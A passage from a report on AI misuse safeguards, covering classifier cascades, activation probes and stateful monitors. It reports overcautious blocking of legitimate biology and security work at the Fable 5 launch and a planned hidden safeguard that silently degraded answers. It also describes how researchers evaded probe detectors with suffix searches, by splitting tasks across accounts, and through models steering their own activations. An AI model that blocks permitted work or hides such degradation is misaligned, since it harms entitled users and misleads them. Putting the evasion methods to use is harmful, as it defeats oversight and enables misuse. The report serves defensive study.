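The evidence for lower compute use is stronger than the evidence for better protection. At the rate for the older pair of classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Combining the three newer designs strengthens the case for better protection, with eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. But the systems also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards during the testing. They argue that the choice of model matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection.

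### OpenAI's activation classifiers

The safeguards for GPT-5.6 form a similar cascade and include activation probes, which OpenAI calls "activation classifiers". OpenAI's first check detects whether a conversation is about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, whereas Anthropic's detects signs of a harmful exchange. A topic check should be harder to evade, because an attacker who hides a malicious purpose usually still has to discuss the subject. But it also sends a lot of legitimate scientific work to the second model.

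For the highest-risk uses, the system pauses the answer while the second model judges it. This reduces how much harmful content can reach the user before the second model finishes, but it also delays answers for some innocent users.

OpenAI has to train a separate activation classifier for each model because activation patterns differ between models. A text classifier can guard a new model without being retrained, since its only input is text.

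OpenAI tested its complete monitoring system on difficult examples, some from real traffic and some synthetic. The monitors caught 94.8% of the high-risk biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. In biology, checks on the request alone caught 87.7% and checks on the answer alone caught 89.7%, so using both added about five percentage points to the better result. In cybersecurity, checks on the answer alone caught 79.8%, and adding checks on the request raised that by less than one percentage point.

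OpenAI chose hard and borderline cases for this test, so the monitors probably miss a smaller share of ordinary misuse. The figures also cover the whole system and don't measure how much the activation classifiers contributed.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes the user's input, and do not check its answers. Cybersecurity is hard for any monitor because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

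The researchers found that a simple probe could fail almost completely on long inputs because it averaged its scores over the whole text. A long prompt could therefore hide a short harmful request, much as fluent text can hide a gibberish suffix from a perplexity filter.

The solution was again to score short windows. The probe the researchers chose for most of their experiments calculates a weighted average for each ten-token window and uses the highest one.

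Longer texts also provide more chances for a false alarm. Some designs that relied on the single highest-scoring token flagged 44% or even 82% of harmless long prompts. Training a probe on long inputs worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The table compares the simple probe and the chosen probe with a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reads the text and judges whether it is harmful.

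| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten by an AI model missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Probe with ten-token windows | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The windows solved the problem of length but did little against rewritten attacks. To create those attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each harmful request into a story, and another model confirmed that the answer would still be harmful. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

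Probes were still worth using because they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model that reads the text. The researchers also built a cascade with two thresholds. It allows a request if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends only the requests in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

When about 8% of requests fell in that middle band, the cascade made slightly fewer errors than Flash did when run on every request, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the two may be equally accurate. Google has since used this work to put probes into the public version of Gemini.

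### JBShield and attacks designed to beat a probe

Anthropic argues that probes are hard to evade because an attacker can influence a model's answer much more easily than its internal state. That may be true when the attacker is a customer who sees only the answers, but researchers who could read a model's activations have evaded several detectors of this kind.

JBShield, one such detector, checks an open-weight model's activations for two patterns, one that indicates harmful content and one that indicates a jailbreak. It flags a prompt only if both are strong enough. Its developers reported that no attacks succeeded on Meta's Llama 3 8B, even attacks they designed to evade JBShield.

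Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, attacked JBShield again with an automated search for suffixes. The detector's weak point was that it required two patterns, so an attacker had to suppress only one. In the main test, the search produced suffixes for 88 of 100 harmful requests, and 47 of those 88 (53.4%) evaded the detector and obtained a harmful answer. JBShield can also adjust the activations to push the model towards a refusal, and with this turned on, the success rate was 30.7%. Recalibrating the detector on more or fewer examples did not solve the problem.

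#### The rebuilt detector

Derya and Sunar then built a detector that is harder to evade. Earlier research had found a direction in the activations that is closely linked to refusal. The new detector measures how well a prompt's activations line up with that direction at three layers and at each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It compares these with the usual pattern for a group of known prompts:

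*d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))*

Here *f* is the list of 15 numbers for the new prompt and *μ* is the average list for the group. The matrix *Σ* describes how much each number normally varies and how the numbers vary together, so an unusual combination counts as distant even if each number looks ordinary. The detector calculates the prompt's distance from a group of harmless prompts and from a group of openly harmful ones, and flags it if it is far from both. It lets openly harmful requests through because the model's refusal training should deal with them.

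This detector caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield. The researchers then designed new attacks with full knowledge of how it works. The best one succeeded on 7% of requests and needed 13 times as many search steps. An attacker has to weaken the refusal while keeping the activations close to the harmless pattern, but weakening the refusal also moves them away from it.

A more patient attacker might do better than 7%, because the researchers stopped each search after 600 steps and the average search used 515. They also set the detector to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, whereas Anthropic's 2026 system refuses 0.05% of real traffic. When set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, the detector caught only 81% of the original attacks. The detector also caught just 58% of the fluent jailbreaks from a method in which an AI model keeps rewriting the request, compared with 77% for JBShield.

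#### Other detectors under attack

Zhang and colleagues ran similar tests on four other detectors that use internal signals. When they designed attacks for each detector, an average of 60% of attempts on Llama 2 and 88% on Vicuna evaded detection and produced a harmful answer. Their own detector, which follows how a prompt's position among known examples changes from layer to layer, kept the rate below 20% on both models.

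JBShield's developers had also tested their detector against their own adaptive attacks and found that none succeeded. The results Zhang and colleagues report for their detector, and the 7% from Derya and Sunar, need the same kind of outside test before anyone can rely on them.

Attacks can still evade a probe that reads activations while the model answers. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) describes a probe that checks the beginning of a Llama model's answer. It caught every attack that tried to delay the harmful content, but only 65% of the attacks that the researchers had selected for their low probe scores. The selected attacks succeeded 30% of the time.

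A text classifier can make up for some of this weakness. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports an experiment on prompt injection with a small open-weight model. A suffix designed to fool the probe reduced the share of attacks the probe caught from 100% to 47.5%, but reduced the share caught by a separate text classifier only from 62.5% to 60%. The result supports Anthropic's decision to combine the two, though the attacker did not try to fool both at once.

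In most of these experiments, the attackers knew the model's parameters and exactly how the detector worked. Customers of Claude or GPT-5.6 know neither, so they can't run the same searches directly, but they may not always need to. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can partly control their own activations when prompted to, well enough to evade simple probes. A production system that also has a text classifier would be harder to fool this way, provided that the probe still passes the exchange on to the classifier.

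## False alarms, thresholds and cost

Because harmful requests are rare, most of the exchanges a monitor flags can be harmless even if it classifies almost every exchange correctly. Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones will flag 95 harmful exchanges and about 50,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in 530 is correct. The 0.05% rate is realistic, since it matches the refusal rate Anthropic reported for its 2026 classifiers.

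### Base rates and precision

Statisticians call the share of flags that are correct the precision. It depends on the base rate *π* (the share of exchanges that are harmful), the detection rate *d* and the false positive rate *f*:

*precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)*

In the example, *π* is one in a million. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million too, more than 500 times lower than 0.05%.

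A second check on the flagged exchanges is more practical. If it catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 90 true and 500 false flags remain, and precision rises from 0.2% to about 15%.

This calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors. In practice, the second stage is probably more likely to flag a harmless exchange if the first stage also flagged it. If the second stage wrongly flagged 20% of these exchanges instead of 1%, about 10,000 false flags would remain and the precision would be below 1%. This is one reason to combine different kinds of monitor, as Cunningham and colleagues did with a probe and a text classifier.

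The effect of false flags depends on what the company does with them. If it only blocks flagged exchanges, it will block one harmless exchange in 2,000, and most users will rarely notice. If people spend five minutes reviewing each flag, the single monitor creates about 4,200 hours of work and the two-stage system about 49. Banning every flagged user would punish hundreds of innocent people for each guilty one. A company can therefore block an answer on much weaker evidence than it needs to close an account.

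False alarms also fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse. If 1% of exchanges concern biology and all the false alarms are among them, a filter with an overall false-alarm rate of 0.05% blocks about 5% of harmless biology requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore measured false positives separately on random traffic and on "hard negatives", harmless requests that are easy to mistake for attacks.

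### Choosing a threshold

A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. Lowering this threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

Suppose the scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for harmless requests and another centred on 5 for harmful ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares two thresholds.

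| | Threshold of 3.29 | Threshold of 2.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 0.05% | 1% |
| Harmful requests caught | 96% | 99.6% |
| Harmful requests caught when a disguise lowers their scores by 2 | 39% | 75% |

The lower threshold blocks 20 times as many harmless requests. It catches only a few percentage points more of the undisguised harmful requests, but almost twice as many of the disguised ones. A developer who expects jailbreaks therefore has a reason to block more requests than ordinary misuse would justify.

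The right threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *B* be the cost of blocking a harmless request and *H* the cost of answering a harmful one. Blocking is the better choice when the probability of harm, *p*, satisfies:

*p > B / (B + H)*

If answering a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. Nearly all requests close to that threshold will be harmless.

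Anthropic's safety margin follows this reasoning. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a jailbreak that makes requests look only slightly safer mostly lets through requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any previous launch. But the margin does little against a technique that disguises requests completely. In the example, a disguise that lowered the scores by 5 would make harmful requests indistinguishable from harmless ones, and even the lower threshold would catch only 1% of them.

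### Rerouting instead of refusing

A developer can make false alarms less disruptive by sending flagged requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A biology student whose harmless question was flagged would still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

Rerouting flagged requests to a weaker model is safe only if that model can't provide the dangerous help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the classifiers triggered consistently in its cybersecurity tests, so the model performed almost the same as Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave users no additional ability in this area.

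Developers who used the model through Anthropic's programming interface did not get this fallback by default. The interface blocked a flagged request and returned a reason, and developers had to turn on rerouting or program their own alternative. A false alarm could therefore interrupt an automated task.

### Claude Fable 5 at launch

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is hard to compare with a rate per exchange. If a session contained 20 exchanges with equal and independent chances of triggering the safeguards, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges. Some of those triggers would be correct rather than false alarms.

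The average does not show that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic later explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that this was intentional. Its tests had suggested that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they could not find elsewhere. Legitimate research can also look dangerous. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic chose a very broad classifier because a more precise one would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

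An outside test in June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows how broad the classifier was. The tester sent Fable 5 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects:

| Subject | Questions blocked out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
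| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them. The sample is so small that 15 blocks out of 15 are consistent with a true block rate as low as about 82%, and the difference between high-school biology and virology could be chance. But the result for biology fits Anthropic's description.

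The zero rate for computer security is less informative because the true rate could be as high as about 18%. The questions also tested textbook knowledge, while the cyber classifiers were trained mainly on long practical tasks.

### Complaints and replies

Security professionals soon reported that practical work triggered the classifiers. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told the magazine CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said standard cancer terminology had set off the safeguards, according to ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that some users' sessions also stopped in the middle of a task.

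The strongest objection was to a safeguard that users could not see. Anthropic had planned to make Fable 5 less effective at helping people develop advanced language models, without telling them when it did so. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) objected to a model that silently corrupts its replies. Hidden interventions also make false positives harder to correct, because a user who gets a poor answer doesn't know there is anything to report.

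Anthropic acknowledged that it had underestimated the need for transparency, according to ilsoftware.it. Within two days of the launch, it replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to an Opus model. It had already admitted that the settings for its biology and cyber classifiers were stricter than ideal, and it promised to narrow them.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz defended the launch by arguing that the realistic alternative was to use Opus all the time. He still wanted Anthropic to reduce the 5% to 1% and eventually to 0.1%. His argument is convincing for most users, who gained a better model for nearly everything they did. Biologists gained much less, since Fable 5 sent almost all biology questions to Opus.

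### The same request for attack and defence

Some blocks are difficult to classify as right or wrong because the request is dual use, meaning that it could serve either a harmful or a legitimate purpose. In July 2026, Anthropic published four categories for cybersecurity:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
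| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow; a block is probably a false positive |

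Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. They use many of the same methods as criminals, so the difference is who is doing the work and whether they are authorised to do it.

A classifier that reads only the text can't tell a defender from an attacker when both send the same request, however accurate it becomes. If 999 defenders and one attacker send identical requests, it either blocks 999 legitimate users or lets the attacker through. To separate them, a company needs information about the users, which is why Anthropic gives vetted professionals access to models with fewer restrictions.

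Better classifiers can reduce false alarms on benign work, but adding a classifier to block a specific attack can increase them. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1 after a suspension, it added a classifier to block a bypass that Amazon researchers had reported. The classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more routine coding and debugging.

### Fewer blocks from August to November

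On August 7, Anthropic replaced the broad biology classifier. It got feedback from experts, rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, lab results and school biology, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

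Fable 5.1 followed on September 1, with 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of this reduction came from a policy change rather than better accuracy. Anthropic began letting all users search for vulnerabilities in source code, though not develop exploits for them, so the new system allowed some requests that the old one had blocked on purpose.

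Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the classifiers for Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than those for 5.1. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If these reductions can be combined with the earlier ones, biology blocks were down to about 9% of their launch level and cyber blocks to about 16%. The estimate is rough because Anthropic measured the reductions on different products and did not always count the same thing.

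### Whether more harmful requests got through

Developers can't measure the miss rate directly by checking a random sample of traffic, because harmful exchanges are too rare. If one exchange in a million is harmful, a sample of 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing any. Developers therefore test their classifiers on collections of harmful examples and hire people to attack the classifiers.

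When it announced the August biology update, Anthropic said only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. It gave no miss rate, so readers can't tell from the announcement whether the 85% reduction let more harmful requests through.

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at a set of exploit-writing tasks, after an average of 27 steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the new classifiers reached the maximum score on harmful cyber examples. This is reassuring about plain requests, but a perfect score can't show whether there was a small loss of protection on harder cases.

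An adaptive test provides better evidence. Anthropic gave an AI attacker 400 calls to the protected model and a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files in a sealed test environment. The attacker could see when the safeguards blocked it, return to an earlier point and try something else. Over eight runs per model, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

Outside testers also found no large weakness:

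- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and built no complete exploit with Fable 5.1 alone.
- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones.

Trajectory Labs got working exploits in four sessions by splitting the work into requests that looked defensive or educational, then using a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic's policy allowed the separate requests, so these results show a limit of judging requests individually more than an error in the classifier.

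The underlying model also became slightly less strict. Without the extra classifiers or a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.7% of harmful requests across 16 policy areas, compared with 96.9% for Fable 5. With the system prompt used on Anthropic's website, both models scored 99.5%.

Judging by the tests, Fable 5.1 is unlikely to have lost much cyber protection. But Anthropic ran or commissioned the tests, and they do not measure harm from requests the model now permits. Criminals as well as defenders can ask Fable 5.1 to find flaws in open-source software. Anthropic still blocks requests to find flaws in compiled programs, which attackers need to make more often because they lack the source code. It argues that defenders gain more than attackers from finding vulnerabilities. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic says the safeguards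 for Fable 5.2 are as robust as those for 5.1.

### Computing cost and delay

Cost also limits how carefully a company can check each exchange. In a cascade, the cheap monitor's threshold determines how often the expensive one runs. If the cheap monitor sends a share *b* of the traffic to the expensive one, the expensive monitor costs more in total than the cheap one when each of its checks costs more than 1/*b* times as much as a cheap check. That break-even point is 20 times the price of a cheap check if *b* is 5%, and 1,000 times if *b* is 0.1%.

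*Escalate or Close* (2026) calculated these limits for systems that detect attacks on websites, which face the same problem. For a service with ten million requests a day, running one small AI model on every request would cost about $93,000 a year, and a more expensive model would cost $614,000.

The study also tested putting a filter that needs even less compute in front of the small model. The small model alone caught 99% of one type of attack that was missing from its training data. When a simple filter based on short text patterns first selected the most suspicious 20% of requests, the combined system caught only 19%. With a better language model as the filter, the system caught 79%. These figures are for web attacks, not jailbreaks, but they show how much a simple first filter can miss when an attack is unfamiliar.

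A monitor that reasons about an exchange before reaching a verdict takes time, and users have to wait if the system holds back the answer until it finishes. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content to send to its Safety Reasoner, a model that checks content against written policies. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI sometimes runs the Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the main model continues without waiting for the verdict. This avoids the delay, but a harmful answer may reach the user before the monitor flags it, and the company can then act only against the account.

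## Monitoring whole conversations and accounts

A monitor that checks one exchange at a time can miss a harmful project if every part looks harmless. Someone planning to break into a company's network might ask for help mapping it in one conversation and for help testing a login in another, and an honest system administrator could have sent either request. The attacker can also spread the requests over several accounts, or over models from different companies, and combine the answers privately.

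Defenders can respond by recording each user's requests. This catches many attacks that single-exchange monitors miss. It works much less well against people who use many accounts, and it requires storing data that some customers want deleted.

### How much splitting helps an attacker

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, assumed an attacker with two models, a weak one without safeguards and a strong one that refuses harmful requests. The attacker puts innocent-looking questions to the strong model and uses the weak one to combine the answers. The benefit of the strong model is then:

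*uplift = success rate with both models − success rate with the weak model alone*

To measure this, the researchers generated thousands of candidate questions and kept 50 multiple-choice biology questions that weak models get wrong and safety-trained models refuse. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of these correctly when asked directly. The best of four jailbreaks raised that to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused far less often, the best jailbreak reached 88.7% and splitting reached 82.0%. Splitting therefore seems to help most against the models that refuse most. Some of the 50.6% comes from guessing, since the weak model alone scored about as well as chance.

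*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models on two complete harmful projects instead of exam questions. An attempt counted as successful if the results contained at least half the items on a checklist. On average, 18.7% of attempts succeeded when the whole project was in one prompt, 26% when its parts were in successive turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a new session. Splitting the project did not noticeably help against some models, including GPT-5.4.

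Monitors that check one exchange at a time see little evidence of harm when someone splits a harmful task across several exchanges. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that three guard models classified about 97% of the parts of split tasks as harmless when they saw each part alone.

### Defences with a memory

The simplest defence is to have a monitor reread a user's most recent messages. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that this works when about half the messages are harmful, but an attacker can evade it by sending so many harmless messages that the harmful ones are no longer among the most recent.

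They therefore built a buffer that keeps a user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however long ago the user sent them. A second model reads these prompts together and decides whether the user is harmful. The researchers measured detection with AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With a much smaller Llama Guard model that the researchers had trained on examples of split tasks, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

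The test was hard because the "harmless" users were also asking parts of technical questions from a collection about dangerous subjects. Ordinary users would be easier to tell apart from attackers. But mixing in harmless requests considerably raised the false positive rate of every classifier tested.

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, keeps a record of what the user has obtained. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a model reads only the assistant's answers and marks which components they supplied. The user's inventory combines these marks:

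*inventory = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ*

Here *vⱼ* is a list of ones and zeros for session *j*, with a one for each component the session supplied. A component stays in the inventory once any session has supplied it, and repeated or harmless sessions add nothing. The detector flags the user when the inventory contains a large enough share of the components for any listed attack.

Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 cases:

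| Detector | Attacks caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Judges the user's 20 most suspicious messages together | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% |

Most of the improvement came from having a memory of any kind. The two detectors with a memory differed by only about five attacks, which could be chance. Magnet had a clearer advantage when an attacker flooded the history with 25 copies of one session. Its detection rate fell from 73% to 66%, while the other detector's fell from 59% to 43%.

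Magnet can recognise only attacks that experts have already broken down into components. The inventory also never shrinks, so someone who teaches computer security could innocently fill it over a few years.

A monitor that reads a user's entire history does not seem to work well, even though it does not need a way to select what to remember. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) reports that such a monitor and one that judged each session separately both lost about half their detection rate when attacks were spread across sessions. A monitor that remembered the 50 most telling fragments did better. Reading everything also lets harmless-looking messages from different sessions combine into an instruction that manipulates the monitor.

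### The arithmetic of repeated requests

As Redwood Research calculated, a monitor that misses most harmful requests can still catch someone who makes many of them. If it detects 20% of harmful requests, someone who makes 30 has a 99.9% chance of triggering at least one flag. But harmless users also make many requests. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, a harmless account with 1,000 requests has a 39% chance of at least one flag. A company that investigated every flagged account would therefore investigate a large share of its most active customers.

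Requiring several flags makes the two groups much easier to separate:

| Flags required | Harmful account identified (30 harmful requests) | Harmless account wrongly identified (1,000 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 39% |
| 3 | 96% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 75% | 0.02% |

With a threshold of five, the company misses a quarter of the harmful accounts but wrongly identifies only about one harmless account in 6,000.

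These figures assume that each request has an independent chance of being flagged, which is unrealistic for both harmless users and attackers. If biologists are 1% of users and receive all the false positives, the monitor flags about 5% of their requests, as in the earlier example. A biologist who makes 1,000 requests would then get about 50 flags and almost certainly exceed the threshold. The company would wrongly identify about 1% of harmless accounts instead of 0.02%, nearly all of them belonging to biologists. An attacker's flags are correlated too, since a technique that gets past the monitor once will often do so again.

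An attacker can weaken the defence by using several accounts, even if the errors are independent. Splitting the 30 requests equally among three accounts cuts the chance that any of them reaches five flags from 75% to about 10%. With six accounts the chance is about 0.2%, and with ten it is zero, because each account makes only three requests. The company could lower the threshold to one flag, but it would again suspect 39% of its active harmless users. It therefore needs some way to recognise that the accounts belong to the same attacker.

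### Linking evidence across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that looks for related activity without knowing who owns each account. It works in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. Another model converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its content.
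3. The system compares this list with the averages of existing groups of similar conversations, and adds the conversation to the closest group or starts a new one.
4. If a group has collected enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

Comparing a request with a limited number of groups is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. For about 99% of traffic, the system added almost no delay.

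The researchers tested the new monitor on cyberattacks that AI agents had divided among several accounts, hidden in harmless traffic. When there were ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 81% to 87% of the attacks while wrongly refusing 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with a similar false positive rate caught 75%. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the ordinary one 55%, both at a false positive rate of 1.47%.

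The advantage would probably be smaller in a commercial service, where harmful conversations are far rarer than one in 100. The monitor's false positive rate of 1.47% is about 30 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's 2026 classifiers refused. At that rate, the monitor would be better suited to choosing conversations for further review than to blocking them.

Six red-teamers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, using 1,159 user identities. They could see its suspicion scores and how it grouped their conversations. They found that changing the vocabulary or file names could scatter an attack among several groups and delay its detection, so the researchers changed the monitor to consider several related groups at once. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks better than expected, because people who are developing a jailbreak tend to try similar versions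 of it from one account after another. These similarities can link the attempts even when an attacker changes accounts to avoid a ban. The researchers state that someone who works very hard to disguise the parts of a task can still hide evidence and complete some of it.

### Long agent tasks

To carry out one request, an AI agent may take dozens of steps, such as reading files, running programs and sending emails. A monitor has to judge both whether and when the task becomes harmful. If it intervenes too early, it interrupts legitimate work, and if it intervenes too late, the agent may already have sent stolen data to the attacker.

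Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested the timing of monitors' first flags on about 6,200 simulated agent records in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. In each harmful task, they marked a window that begins when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. A monitor's first flag counted as well timed only if it fell inside this window.

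For the split tasks, they used a collection that Yueh-Han and colleagues published in 2025 with a "lightweight sequential monitor", which rechecks all the requests so far whenever a new one arrives. Yueh-Han and colleagues counted a flag as correct if it came at or before the request that made the harmful goal achievable, so their test did not penalise a monitor for flagging too early.

The table gives results for split tasks with Google's open-weight Gemma 4 as the monitor and a false positive rate of at most 10%. The researchers chose the best threshold for each column separately.

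| What the monitor judges | Harmful tasks flagged | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% |
| The user's probable goal, with a prompt from Yueh-Han and colleagues | 94% | 14% |
| The intent of the whole conversation so far | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, given the conversation so far | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that another model has picked out | 93% | 50% |

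Memory made the monitors much better at recognising harmful tasks, but even the best one flagged only half of them at the right time. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag is useful if it leads to closer monitoring, but it can disrupt legitimate work if it stops the agent.

Pramod and colleagues also created versions of the tasks in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the models they tested, the monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these versions. A company that counted such flags against an account would be counting requests its model had refused. Those requests could be reasonable evidence of a user's intentions, but they are little evidence of whether the user got any help.

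None of the simulated attackers was trying to fool a particular monitor, so the detection rates are probably too high for a determined attacker.

OpenAI monitors all work in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). The monitor looks for actions the agent has no authority to take, whether or not the user intended them. OpenAI warned that its checks may interrupt legitimate long-running tasks, including some that do not appear related to cybersecurity. When that happens, users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops.

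### Restrictions, bans and identity checks

A company that suspects an account can restrict it before deciding whether to ban it. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as high risk, and gives its monitors more context about those users' activity. A biologist whose requests were often wrongly flagged would lose some answers but keep the account.

A ban stops an attacker only until they can open or steal another account. Brown and colleagues argued in 2025 that switching accounts still takes time and another means of payment, and that frequent switching can itself look suspicious. They suggested that AI companies could verify customers' identities or payment details more strictly, citing banks' legal duty to know who their customers are. Isak and Dressman suggested linking accounts through payment methods, devices or internet addresses, but did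 not test this. Such links can be wrong. For example, thousands of people at a university may share an internet address.

Identity checks are also less useful against stolen accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that attackers have misused business customers' login credentials. Such an account belongs to a real, verified company, and each request may look ordinary, so the best chance of noticing the theft is to look for changes in how the account is used over time.

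Account checks don't cover requests that the attacker sends elsewhere. If someone divides a project among three companies' models and an open-weight model on their own computer, each company sees only part of it. The buffers and inventories described above would then lack much of the evidence.

### Vetted access

Better knowledge of users can also reduce false alarms, because it lets companies offer vetted professionals capabilities that they block for everyone else.

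At Astra's launch, OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. Organisations whose security work triggers Claude's safeguards can join Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*.

Biologists have a similar need, and the trusted access that OpenAI planned for GPT-5.6 covers biology as well as cybersecurity.

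Vetting lets a company keep strict classifiers for the public without blocking every professional. But vetted accounts are more attractive to thieves because they have fewer safeguards, so the company has more reason to watch them for unusual behaviour.

### Privacy and data retention

Defences that store past prompts and answers conflict with zero data retention, which many businesses want from AI companies. Under a zero data retention agreement, the AI company processes a prompt and its answer but does not store them. Law firms, banks and drug companies use such agreements to protect confidential material.

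On June 9, 2026, Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models and began keeping their prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also look harmless until a monitor checks many requests together.

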